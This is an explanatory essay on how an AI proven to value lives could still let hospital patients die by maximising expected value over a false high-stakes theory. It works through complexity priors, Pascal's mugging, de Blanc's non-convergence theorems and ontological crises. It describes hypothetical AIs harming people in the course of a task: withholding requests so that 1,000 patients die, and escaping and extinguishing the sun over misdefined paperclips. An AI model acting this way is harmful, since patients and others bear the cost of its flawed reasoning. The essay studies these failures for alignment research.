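# When a provably friendly AI maximises expected value over a flawed ontology

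## The worry and the ideas behind it

A friendly AI is an artificial intelligence whose goals are good for humanity and remain good. The name comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described the design features such a system would need in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He and his colleagues later wanted a mathematical proof that the AI has the intended goals and will keep them. But an AI proved friendly in this way could still let people die for nothing if it gave even a little weight to a false theory of the world in which the stakes are enormous.

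Suppose that such an AI runs the computers of a large hospital network, and that its designers have proved that it values every human life equally and always will. One of the machines has a register, a small piece of memory that counts the requests it has handled. According to the true theory of the world, the register does nothing more than this. A second theory fits every observation equally well, but it also predicts that a vast number of people will die if the count passes a certain mark. The count has never passed the mark, so no observation has tested this prediction. To keep the count low, the AI must leave requests unanswered, and 1,000 patients will die as a result. The AI considers the second theory improbable. But it multiplies the number of deaths by their probability, and a small chance of so many deaths outweighs the nearly certain deaths of 1,000 patients. It lets the patients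 die out of the same concern for human life that its designers proved it has, and this saves nobody because the second theory is false.

### The terms of the problem

The AI in this story maximises expected value. An action's expected value is the sum, over all hypotheses about the world, of each hypothesis's probability multiplied by the value of the action's outcome if that hypothesis is true. This is written Σ P(h) × U(a, h), where a is the action and h runs through the hypotheses. Suppose a coastguard can send a fast boat, which will save 100 people with probability 0.9 and nobody otherwise, or a slow boat, which is certain to save 80. The fast boat has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90 lives, so an expected-value maximiser sends it. The formula treats long shots the same way, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving 200 million people has an expected value of 200 lives, more than either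 boat.

U in the formula is the utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome and so determines what the agent tries to increase. The coastguard's utility function counts people saved. If it counted undamaged boats instead, the coastguard might favour the slow boat, even with the same beliefs about the sea.

An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things and variables it uses to describe the world and state its goals. A chess program's ontology includes pieces, squares and turns but not chairs, so the program cannot form any hypothesis, true or false, about the opponent's chair. An agent's world model is its account, in terms of its ontology, of how the world works and what its actions cause. For example, a navigation program whose ontology consists of roads, junctions and speeds can use its world model to calculate when the driver would get home by each route.

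Designers have to state goals in some ontology as well, and it may not match the world model. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, imagine rating an agent by how much diamond exists after it acts, where diamond means a particular structure of atoms. If the agent's world model is a program that simulates quantum physics, someone must work out which parts of the program count as atoms before measuring the diamond. Similarly, the hospital AI can consider the false theory only because its ontology has separate variables for the count in the register and the number of deaths, and because nothing prevents its world model from connecting them.

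The AI also needs a probability for each hypothesis before it sees the evidence. A complexity prior assigns one by writing each hypothesis as a computer program and halving the probability for every extra bit of length. A hypothesis three bits longer than its rival therefore starts out one-eighth as probable. This is a precise version of the old advice to prefer simple explanations, which is usually good advice. But it gives limited protection against the false theory in the hospital, because a theory that copies the true one and adds a single clause need not be much longer.

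Solomonoff induction is the idealised method that applies a complexity prior to every computable hypothesis and updates on evidence. In Ray Solomonoff's original problem, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it, an agent that only observes its environment receives one bit at a time and has to predict the next. Marcus Hutter extended the problem in 2000 to an agent that also acts, and his solution is called AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as an agent with a probability distribution over all computable environments, which picks the actions that lead to high expected reward under that distribution. AIXI is uncomputable, so no real computer could run it. It matters here because it combines the two ingredients of the hospital case, a prior that gives every computable theory some probability and a decision rule that multiplies probability by value.

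The last idea is the friendliness proof, a mathematical proof that an AI design has and keeps the intended goals, given stated assumptions. Programmers can already prove that a sorting program will put any list of names in alphabetical order, provided that the hardware carries out its instructions correctly. A friendliness proof would likewise hold only under its assumptions.

### Why researchers wanted proofs

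Engineers usually gain confidence in a machine by testing it, fixing what fails and testing it again. Yudkowsky distrusted this routine for AI because he expected the AI to rewrite its own program and become far more capable than any version its designers had been able to test.

Self-rewriting is dangerous because it can change an AI's goals. An agent has a reason to preserve its goal, since a successor with a different goal will do less to achieve the original one, but the agent may fail. In an exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited, the programmer Jaan Tallinn argued that harmful side effects become very hard to exclude once a system can inspect and rewrite its own source code. In an October 2013 conversation, whose transcript MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that every self-modification is a potentially critical failure. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence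 Research Institute, the organisation behind most of this work, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013.)

Yudkowsky was concerned about errors that accumulate. If, for example, each rewrite has an independent one in a thousand chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals survive a thousand rewrites with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, and ten thousand rewrites with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Better testing would lower the error rate, but the risk would still compound with each rewrite. He therefore wanted something at the core of self-modification that works every time, as a theorem does, and accepted probabilistic methods in other parts of the system. He expected about 10 per cent of the labour to go into what he called the meta-utility function, the rule from which the AI derives its utility function, and the other 90 per cent into building the rest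 of the AI so that this rule kept working as the system improved itself.

Testing has a separate weakness, which is that success in simulation may not carry over to the real world. Yudkowsky compared testing to drawing from a barrel. After 1,000 good random draws from one barrel, he was willing to trust that the next would fail less than one time in a thousand. Ten thousand successes in simulation don't justify the same confidence about one action in the real world, because that action is a draw from a different barrel. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the point with a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which an automated search process was set to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would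 never have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers of a smarter-than-human system need a precise account of the problem it is to solve and of why this particular system should solve it.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, added a practical reason in a conversation on 21 January 2014 with Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford. Muehlhauser argued that a self-improving AI is too capable for people to simply test it, turn it off, adjust it and test it again (MIRI, 2014). He wanted to verify only part of the system, as with seL4, a small operating-system core that engineers had formally verified and on which they ran ordinary, unverified software. An AI might similarly have a verified component for its central decisions and use whatever works for vision and movement.

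Steinhardt doubted that anyone had shown a need to prove systems safe. He said that researchers who analyse programs are fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement, but that writing a requirement that matches what people intuitively want is harder. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and critic of the institute, reconstructed its argument in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*: an advanced AI without a provably friendly architecture will probably improve itself very fast, and the result will probably be one of the great majority of possible minds whose values do not fit ours. Goertzel thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he rejected them.

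The case for proofs depends heavily on those premises. If capable systems arrive gradually and do not rewrite themselves, designers get many more test cases close to the ones that matter. Even so, the proof programme was a reasonable response to the real problem of keeping goals stable in a system that nobody can safely debug by trial and error. Yudkowsky said its theorems would cover the AI's reasoning but not its environment, so the hospital case could still occur.

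Yudkowsky's later position is more guarded. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, has a page titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, and the answer is no. According to the page, such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the real world works. That argument concerns mistakes by the people who write the proof, whereas in the hospital the AI makes the mistake, which can happen even if the proof is sound.

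### Where the worry comes from

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the general point in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, part of which appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI and had a formal argument, which it believed to be airtight, that the AI's utility function was friendly. They were also to suppose that 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked the argument. Even then, he put the probability of an outcome as bad as that of an unfriendly AI above 90 per cent.

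Karnofsky began from a comment by Wei Dai, who had drawn a comparison with cryptography. Cryptographers have decades of experience with security proofs, yet they still find errors in the proofs or in the formal definitions of security. Karnofsky thought this understated the danger. He wrote that the utility function might be well specified and safe while the AI's model of the world was flawed, perhaps in its prior or in how it matched observations to predictions. The flaw might stay hidden until the AI had made "substantial changes to its environment". The flaw in the hospital register is hidden in this way, because the false clause concerns a count that the machine has never reached.

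Karnofsky did not claim to have a tight argument, and his 90 per cent figure covers all kinds of failure together. He also borrowed an important premise from his opponents, that even a small error would probably lead to catastrophe. This needs explaining for errors of belief, since a driver with a slightly wrong map usually loses only a few minutes. Enormous stakes would explain it, because when an agent multiplies probabilities by stakes, a slightly wrong probability can determine a decision about thousands of lives. Karnofsky does not make this argument in the passage.

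One commenter under the post came nearer to this worry, imagining an AI, built to be friendly, that takes over the world's computing infrastructure and halts most other AI work, but is then hampered by its sensitivity to "Pascalian considerations". The phrase alludes to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of a vast but finite outcome determines an expected-value maximiser's choice. The commenter blamed the AI's formal, consistent decision theory and suspected that a less formal design would not have this trouble. The passing remark includes no false theory or arithmetic, but it does link a friendly AI's rigour to its vulnerability.

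Errors of belief came up again in the October 2013 conversation, when Steinhardt asked why Yudkowsky regarded values as more fragile than beliefs. Dario Amodei wondered about an AI that had grown up in a virtual world and whose code contained assumptions nobody knew were there. Muehlhauser mentioned an AI with a hard-coded approximation of Solomonoff induction, which could never represent certain hypotheses that might be true. (The hospital AI, by contrast, can represent the truth and gives it most of its confidence, but also takes account of something false.) Yudkowsky answered that reality corrects false beliefs in a way that it does not correct values, and said that inaccurate world models were not the source of his fears. Nobody raised the possibility that a false theory might gain influence because its stakes were large.

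The January 2014 conversation might plausibly contain that idea, because the summary MIRI (2014) posted with it lists Knightian uncertainty among the topics. This is uncertainty to which people cannot attach definite probabilities, and an agent that acknowledged it might hesitate to multiply probabilities by values. On this topic, however, the transcript has only a disagreement over whether AI researchers should give probabilities for when human-level AI will arrive. MIRI edited and paraphrased the text, so Steinhardt may have said something closer to the worry, but the transcript gives no grounds for crediting him with it. It is fairer to credit Karnofsky, for the general claim that a safe utility function can coexist with a dangerous prior.

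### Wrong beliefs, wrong values and lies

Most discussion of dangerous AI concerns wrong values, and Yudkowsky gave an example in 2013. An AI makes people happy while the only way it can produce smiles is to make people smile. Once it can produce smiles directly, it covers everything with smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei objected that such an AI must have a very poor model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between happiness and a smiley face perfectly well, and that its programmers had misunderstood what it was trying to do.

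Telling each AI the whole truth would show how that failure differs from the hospital case. The smile-maker would learn nothing that gave it a reason to stop. The hospital AI would learn that the register is only a counter and would immediately go back to answering requests, without any repair to its utility function.

The line between values and beliefs is less sharp in an AI that has to learn its values from evidence about people. Steinhardt pointed out that if the meta-utility function is right, working out the particular utility function is the same kind of task as forming the AI's other beliefs, so the same faults could affect both. An AI with a false theory of human psychology might then end up with the wrong values. The hospital case avoids this complication by assuming that the values are already right.

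The case also differs from deception. In the usual telling of Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to cause immense harm unless the victim hands over money. The victim can doubt the stranger's honesty, or make threats pointless by adopting a policy of never paying. The commenter under Karnofsky's objection allowed that an AI might similarly disregard certain influences as "blackmail". These responses don't help with the register, because nobody has made a threat, nobody profits if the AI gives in, and the hypothesis comes from the AI's own list of possible worlds.

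Most people would refuse to let 1,000 patients die for the sake of a remote possibility, and might fairly object that the hospital AI, which does so, has the wrong values. But someone can agree that a billion deaths are a million times worse than a thousand and still refuse to let a tiny probability of a billion deaths decide what they do. That person disagrees with the AI about how to act under uncertainty, and may agree with how it values lives. Proving that the AI seeks to maximise the expected number of lives saved would not resolve the disagreement, because the AI already does that.

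## How a few extra bits of complexity can decide an action

Whether the hospital AI lets its patients die depends on k, the number of bits by which the false theory is longer than the true one, and N, the number of people who will die, according to the false theory, if the count in the register passes the mark. If the AI keeps the count low, 1,000 people will die whichever theory is true.

### The arithmetic of the register

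The false theory is k bits longer than the true one, so a complexity prior gives it 2^-k times the true theory's probability. Bayes' rule then multiplies this ratio by the probability the false theory assigned to the observations, divided by the probability the true theory assigned to them. The two hospital theories assigned the same probability to every observation, so the multiplier is 1 and the ratio stays at 2^-k.

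Suppose the true theory has almost all the probability. If the AI lets the count rise, the expected number of deaths is N × 2^-k. If it keeps the count low, 1,000 people die. It therefore keeps the count low whenever N × 2^-k is greater than 1,000.

Suppose the false theory is 40 bits longer than the true one, and N is 10^16, more than a million times the number of people alive today. Since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion, letting the count rise leads to about 9,100 expected deaths (10^16 divided by 1.1 trillion), and the AI lets 1,000 patients die to avoid them.

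A population much smaller than 10^16 has the same effect if the false theory is a little simpler. With k = 20 and N = 8 billion, roughly the number of people now alive, the false theory has about a millionth of the true theory's probability. The expected number of deaths is 8 billion divided by 1,048,576, or about 7,600, so the AI again lets the patients die.

The table gives the expected deaths from letting the count rise for several values of k. The AI keeps the count low when the expected deaths exceed 1,000.

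| Extra bits (k) | Expected deaths if N = 8 billion | Expected deaths if N = 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7,629 | 9.5 billion |
| 22 | 1,907 | 2.4 billion |
| 23 | 954 | 1.2 billion |
| 40 | 0.007 | 9,095 |
| 43 | 0.0009 | 1,137 |
| 44 | 0.0005 | 568 |

With 8 billion lives at stake, the AI sacrifices its patients at k = 22 but treats them at k = 23, a difference of one bit. The result is less sensitive to the true theory's probability. If other theories took up a tenth of the total probability, the 7,629 deaths in the first row would fall to about 6,900, and the AI would make the same choice.

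The AI has made no mistake in its calculation. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent can achieve a higher expected reward than the idealised agent AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. An agent can be optimal in this sense and still do badly in the real hospital, which is just one environment, because it is guarding against a less probable world in which the register kills people.

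The false theory can need only 20 extra bits because k measures just the added clause, which connects two existing variables and need not supply a mechanism. Describing in ordinary text how a counter might kill everyone on Earth would take far more, since text uses eight bits for each character and 20 bits would hold only two and a half letters. The number of victims need not add many bits either. Writing an arbitrary number of about 8 billion in binary takes 33 bits, which is already too many, but if the theory includes the population, the clause can refer to all of it at once.

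The length also depends on the language in which the AI writes its theories. The idealised computer whose programming language fixes these lengths is called a universal Turing machine, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) treats the choice of machine as a long-standing open question. The paper also shows that the choice has large effects, since AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a standard measure of machine intelligence if the measure uses a different universal prior from AIXI's own. A clause that takes 20 bits in one language might take 200 in another, and at 200 bits the expected deaths among 8 billion people would be practically zero. By this arithmetic, a threat to the present population is enough to decide what the AI does if the dangerous clause is short in the AI's language.

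### Stakes that grow faster than complexity

A complexity prior makes longer theories less probable, but Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *Pascal's Mugging* that this cannot protect the AI against very large threats, because a threat can grow in size much faster than it grows in complexity. He imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and claims to have magic powers from outside our world, which may be a computer simulation. The stranger threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the victim refuses to pay.

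The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3↑(3↑3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion threes. The number in the stranger's threat has four arrows.

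A short program can compute any of these numbers, given enough time and memory. Solomonoff induction penalises a program for its length but not for the time or memory it needs. One extra arrow turns the thirteen-digit number 3↑↑3 into the tower 3↑↑↑3. If that arrow adds one character, or eight bits, to the program, it divides the theory's probability by only 256.

Yudkowsky accepted that the stranger's story is more complex than it sounds. A full version would have to describe an outer world with huge computing power and explain how the stranger communicates with it, and each detail makes the story less probable. But the lower probability makes little difference when the stakes are so large. He imagined a probability written as a decimal point, then enough zeros to match the length of the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability gives a number that is, for practical purposes,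 still 3↑↑↑↑3.

For most large numbers, the probability falls about as fast as the stakes rise, because each doubling in size takes roughly another bit to write down. An arbitrary number near 10^16, for example, takes about 53 bits. The trouble comes from large numbers with a short description, such as a power of ten or a number in arrow notation. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on possible solutions, explains that if the probability falls more slowly than the reward rises, a mugger can keep raising the offer until the agent accepts. If it falls in proportion or faster, an agent that rejects a small offer will also reject a large one. Under a complexity prior, the probability falls too slowly when the mugger names easily described numbers.

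The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version with smaller numbers in 2009, and *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues it. A mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for the 10 livres in his wallet and promises to bring back more the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what is in the wallet. The expected value of that offer is 20,000 ÷ 1,000 = 20 livres, twice what Pascal would give up. Pascal is an easy target because he names his probability before he hears the offer.

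Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, thought that Bostrom's version missed the point. Bostrom's mugger eventually offers a quintillion (10^18) days of happiness, and Yudkowsky was willing to put the probability that a random person has such powers below one in 10^18. A threat to a googol (10^100) people would not defeat a complexity prior either, because one could reply that the full hypothesis takes more than 332 bits to write, which gives it a prior probability below 2^-332, or about 10^-100. He thought the stakes must involve at least two exponentiations, as in 10^(10^100), to outweigh the complexity penalty. Ordinary hypotheses about the visible universe, which contains about 10^80 atoms, should cause no difficulty.

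This is consistent with the case of 8 billion lives and 20 bits, despite the apparent conflict, because Yudkowsky was counting all the complexity of a strange scenario, including an outer universe and the mind of its ruler, whereas k is only the difference in complexity between two theories that share almost everything. In the hospital, his confidence about ordinary hypotheses amounts to assuming that any clause threatening everyone alive would add at least 23 bits. That assumption seems reasonable if the theory describes the world in terms of atoms, since it would take a long program to pick out which atoms make up a person and what it is for that person to die. It seems much less reasonable if deaths are already a variable in the theory.

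Yudkowsky also regretted giving the mugger so much prominence, and wrote in *Pascal's Muggle* that he had failed to make clear that the problem was "general to situations beyond the Mugger". A complexity prior gives some probability to high-stakes hypotheses before anyone speaks to the agent. The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) likewise argues that the mugger only draws attention to one hypothesis, and that an agent that gives in to him has "already been mugged by" its own decision theory.

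### Whether opposite theories cancel

For every theory on which a high count kills people, there seems to be another on which a low count kills them. If the two are equally probable, their expected deaths cancel out, and the AI can ignore both and look after its patients. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *Pascal's Mugging*. The reader argued that typing QWERTYUIOP might conceivably cause enormous suffering in some world outside ours, but nobody avoids typing it, because it could just as easily save lives. Another reader replied that the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than they would by chance.

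That reply does not help here, because nobody has announced anything about the register. But the AI can still prefer one theory to its opposite by comparing their lengths. Suppose the opposite theory, called the mirror theory here, is one bit longer than the false theory, and so 21 bits longer than the true one. If it is true, 8 billion people will die if the count stays low. Its probability is about one in 2.1 million, so it adds about 3,800 expected deaths to keeping the count low, compared with the 7,600 from letting the count rise. The difference of 3,800 still favours keeping the count low, because it is more than the 1,000 patients lost by doing so.

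The mirror theory should be longer, because the evidence already rules out its simplest version, on which people die whenever the count is low. The count has been low ever since the hospital installed the machine, and nobody has died of it. A version that fits this evidence needs something extra, such as a date by which the count must pass the mark, and one more bit is a modest allowance for that. But different dates give different mirror theories, and their probabilities add up. The same is true of the false theory, which has a different version for each mark. Only the total on each side matters to the AI, and nothing in a complexity prior makes the two totals equal.

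With k = 20 and 8 billion lives at stake, the AI treats its patients only if the mirror theory has at least 87 per cent of the false theory's probability. If the stakes rise to 10^16 lives on both sides, the probabilities have to match to within about one part in ten million. Yudkowsky made the same point in his original post, where whatever tiny differences were left over would decide his AI's choice. He thought Pascal's own wager was easier to answer because its rewards are infinite. For every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who admits only atheists to heaven, and it is easy to argue that infinite rewards are all the same size and cancel.

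An imbalance the other way would not make the AI sensible either. If the mirror theory were one bit shorter than the false theory, the AI would answer every request, as its designers want, but it would do so to push the count past the mark. If real requests came in too slowly, it would have a reason to send itself useless ones.

Hiller and Hasan give the most careful defence of cancellation, and they keep expected value. They argue that the mugger draws Pascal's attention to one remote reward, so he includes it in his calculation but overlooks equally remote rewards for refusing. Another stranger, for example, might give him the same fortune because he refused. Once Pascal sees that a matching possibility offsets the mugger's offer, he may discount the offer. The mugger's demand for a wallet is also evidence against him, since a being with such powers would have little need for one.

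They do not think people may ignore small probabilities in general. Opposing possibilities cancel when the agent has no reason to favour either side. Driving a car, however, has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two do not cancel. Similarly, the chance that an attacker will strike at any particular instant is tiny, but moving away lowers it at every instant, so Pascal is right to step back.

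Unlike a person who wonders about a register, the hospital AI does have such a reason, because its prior assigns a definite penalty to each bit. Hiller and Hasan allow that some of the remote possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, and base their argument on what Pascal can tell from his own position. An AI that calculates the complexity of its theories can tell more, or at least will calculate a difference it can act on. That difference may be worthless. No program can find the length of the shortest description in every case, so a real AI would have to use estimates, and a small error could decide which of two improbable theories it acted on.

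Designers could also choose a language that makes opposite theories equally long. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) proves that something like this is possible. The construction takes any suitable programming language and requires every program to begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. A program runs as usual after POS, but after NEG every reward becomes an equal punishment and vice versa. Each environment then has a reversed version of the same complexity. An agent that ignores rewards gains as much in one as it loses in the other, so its average score over all environments is zero.

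This cancellation holds before the agent has seen any evidence. Once the agent has received a reward, any theory that correctly predicted it has a reversed twin that predicted a punishment, so the twin is ruled out. For the register, designers would need a narrower symmetry that reverses only the untested clause, and they would need another for every other variable the AI has not tested.

Exact cancellation could therefore be justified if the language gives the same length to theories that differ only in the direction of an untested effect, and if the evidence bears equally on both directions. But the evidence will often favour one direction. Computers sometimes break down because a counter has grown too large for its memory, and rarely because a counter is too small. An AI that knew this would be right to think high counts slightly more dangerous than low ones. Multiplied by 8 billion lives,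 that slight difference is enough to decide the action.

### A sum that never settles

Even if the AI's theories cancel perfectly in pairs, their sum may not converge, because there are infinitely many of them. Suppose that they contribute +2, −2, +4, −4, +8, −8 and so on to the expected value of an action. The running total goes 2, 0, 4, 0, 8, 0 and never settles on a value. Alexander and Hutter avoid this by requiring the expected total reward in each environment to lie between −1 and 1. The weighted sum then converges in any order, but a utility function that counts lives has no such limits.

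*Pascal's Muggle* explains why the difficulty affects decisions but not predictions. Any probability a hypothesis gives an observation is between 0 and 1, so long hypotheses with tiny weights add very little to a prediction, and the sum converges. But a hypothesis can attach any utility to an outcome. If the utilities grow faster than the weights shrink, the later terms get larger and the sum has no limit.

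Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University who had discussed the mugging with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved a theorem to this effect. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, represents the environment as a function: the agent enters a whole number and receives a whole number back. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering one that it has never tried. The theorem needs these assumptions:

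- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- A computable function sets a positive lower limit, or floor, on each of these probabilities. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- The utility function depends on the output, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some computable function that grows without bound.

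Under these assumptions, the expected utility of the untried input does not converge. Any computable, unbounded utility function meets the third assumption. A bounded one always has an expected value, because an average cannot lie outside the bounds of the values being averaged. So a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The proof relies on a sequence that outgrows every computable function. Number all programs, and let B(x) be the largest output that any program up to number x gives for the untried input, leaving out programs that never finish. Suppose a computable function F were greater than B for every x. By a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, a program can use its own number in its calculations, so some program, say number p, outputs F(p). By definition, B(p) is then at least F(p), which contradicts the supposition. The same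 argument with a constant added to F shows that B exceeds any computable function infinitely often.

De Blanc then turns programs into hypotheses about the environment. The hypothesis from program n repeats every result the agent has already seen. For an untried input, it produces an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. The utilities of these hypotheses can therefore grow as fast as B, but the computable floor prevents their probabilities from shrinking that fast. So for infinitely many hypotheses, utility times probability is at least 1 in absolute value, and a series with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

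The hospital's false theory belongs to a family of this kind. The nth member agrees with all the observations so far and adds that, if the count passes the mark, the number of deaths will equal the output of program n. The proof needs an input that the agent has never tried, and letting the count pass the mark is one for this AI.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends this result from a single choice to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, as AIXI does, and evaluates whole policies, which are rules for choosing an action after any history. The agent again gives every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower bound. Its utility function applies to the infinite sequence of its perceptions. If the utility is unbounded above, and a program can confirm from finitely many perceptions when it exceeds any given level, every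 policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If the utility is also unbounded below in the same way, every policy's expected utility is undefined, including that of doing nothing.

Cancelling the terms that two actions share does not always make their expected values comparable. An agent could cancel the hypotheses in de Blanc's 2007 proof, because they give the same result for every untried input and so contribute equally to any two untried actions. But a small change makes each hypothesis produce the enormous utility after one action and a fixed, ordinary outcome after the other. The change adds little to each program, so the probabilities still have a computable lower bound, and the differences between the two actions now form a series with infinitely many large terms. The register theory has this form, since it predicts deaths if the count rises and none if it stays low.

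### Choosing without an expected value

The arithmetic with two theories gives the hospital AI a definite but disastrous answer. De Blanc's theorems describe an agent whose options the formula does not rank. Waiting does not help, because it is one of those options. If every policy has infinite expected utility, all policies tie, and the agent has no more reason to save a patient than to let one die.

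A working computer would add up only finitely many theories, so it would always get a number, but that number may depend on where it stops. Suppose that the AI considers theories up to 20 bits longer than the true one, finds the false theory about the register, and keeps the count low. With a limit of 30 bits, it also finds a theory on which 10^16 people die if the count stays low. This adds 9.3 million expected deaths to keeping the count low, so the AI lets it rise. With a limit of 40 bits, it finds a theory on which 10^25 people die if the count passes the mark. This adds about nine trillion expected deaths to letting the count rise, so the AI keeps it low again. Two hospitals with the same AI and the same evidence could treat their patients differently because one had bought a faster computer.

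The AI could also fall back on another rule when its sums fail to converge, such as acting on the most probable theory. That rule would save the patients, but an AI using it would no longer be maximising expected value, and its designers would have to decide when the rule applies. A test for convergence would miss the 20-bit case, because a sum over two theories converges.

The other way out is to drop one of the theorem's assumptions. De Blanc thought the link between utility and perception was the most doubtful one, and compared it to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves. The hospital AI values lives, not reports of lives, so his 2009 theorem does not strictly apply to it. He left open whether the argument extends to such agents. For an AI that counts deaths, the extension looks easy, because a theory can set the number of deaths equal to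 the output of program n, and the proof then works much as before.

An uncomputable utility function can also give every policy a finite expected utility, even if it is unbounded. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a sequence of perceptions by its complexity, measured as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Expected utility stays finite because the prior makes complex sequences correspondingly unlikely. The example proves that exceptions exist, but its goal would be unsuitable for a hospital.

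Restricting or reweighting the hypotheses is more promising, but it affects what the AI believes about everything else. *Pascal's Mugging* considers a penalty on theories that need a lot of time or memory to compute. Such a penalty would remove the computable floor, so de Blanc's proof would no longer work. But it would also favour a universe in which the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because that needs much less memory than one full of real galaxies, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to think it more likely on that account. A leverage penalty, which lowers a theory's probability in proportion to the number of people one agent could affect if it were true, would also remove the floor.

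De Blanc thought that a bounded utility function might be the simplest remedy, and more recent theory fits his view. AIXI normally maximises a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less, so the total is bounded. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend it to agents with other goals, partly because people trying to align an AI may want to specify its utility function directly. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that two histories have almost the same utility if they agree for long enough. They also assume that the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, which means that any continuous utility function over infinite histories is bounded.

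Bounding the utility function guarantees that the expected-value sum converges, but it may not change the AI's decision about the register. If the function counts every death in full up to a trillion, the 20-bit theory still produces 7,600 expected deaths.

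## How a flawed ontology produces high-stakes theories

The false theory about the register is short because the hospital AI's ontology already has a variable for deaths. The ontology therefore affects which disasters the AI can describe in a few bits. It also affects what the AI counts as a death, how many deaths a theory can predict, and whether the true theory is among those the AI considers. A mistake about any of these can lead the AI to sacrifice its patients.

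### When the terms of the goal change meaning

Suppose the hospital AI begins with a list of patients, each either alive or dead, and its designers tell it to keep as many alive as possible. It later adopts a more accurate science in which the world consists of physical processes and contains no patients as such. The AI is now in an ontological crisis, which means that its goal refers to things its new theory does not contain. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the motion of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in its ontology at all. The agent has to translate its goal before it can plan.

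A bad translation can create enormous stakes without any improbable facts. Suppose the hospital AI decides that a person is any process that stores memories and responds to its surroundings, and that a person dies when such a process ends. Many programs on the hospital's computers now count as persons. If the machine clears its memory when the count passes the mark, ending five million small programs, the AI expects five million deaths with near certainty and lets 1,000 patients die to prevent them. Its predictions about the machine are all correct, so more evidence about the machine would not change its decision.

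Any translation is likely to settle some moral questions, often without anyone intending it. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of chimpanzees. People who are used to valuing whole human minds learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them, such as planning and empathy, but not recursive language. A new definition of a person in terms of mental parts will either include chimpanzees or exclude them, even if its author never thought about them. Similarly, an AI built to make diamonds would have to settle whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. That decision would hardly affect the amount of diamond in the world, but a decision that programs are persons could multiply the number of lives at stake many times over.

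*Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (Armstrong, 2013), a forum post about AIs that avoid changing the world much, prompted a long discussion of such cases. One reader, CCC, imagined an AI that has only ever seen metal and so defines a paperclip by its shape alone. It escapes, finds a lake and discovers that it can make the shape out of ice. It then puts out the sun to stop its paperclips from melting. Another reader objected that freezing things would use energy that the AI could spend making more paperclips from solid materials. A third, JGWeissman, pointed out that the cold is only a means to making paperclips, and that the basic error is to count objects made of the wrong material as paperclips.

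The world can also change the meaning of a goal without any new physics. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), designers who told an AI to respect its users' autonomy could not have anticipated an AI that obtains users' consent through a simulated relationship. The paper argues that retraining on new preference data will not solve this, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too pessimistic, since people can invent new terms and express their preferences in them, though they first have to notice that the old terms are no longer adequate.

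### When the ontology allows impossible quantities

Classical physics implies that a hot object shares its energy equally among all the ways light can vibrate. Light has no highest frequency, so the object should give off unlimited power. Physicists call this false prediction the ultraviolet catastrophe. Real objects give off limited power, and quantum physics explains why.

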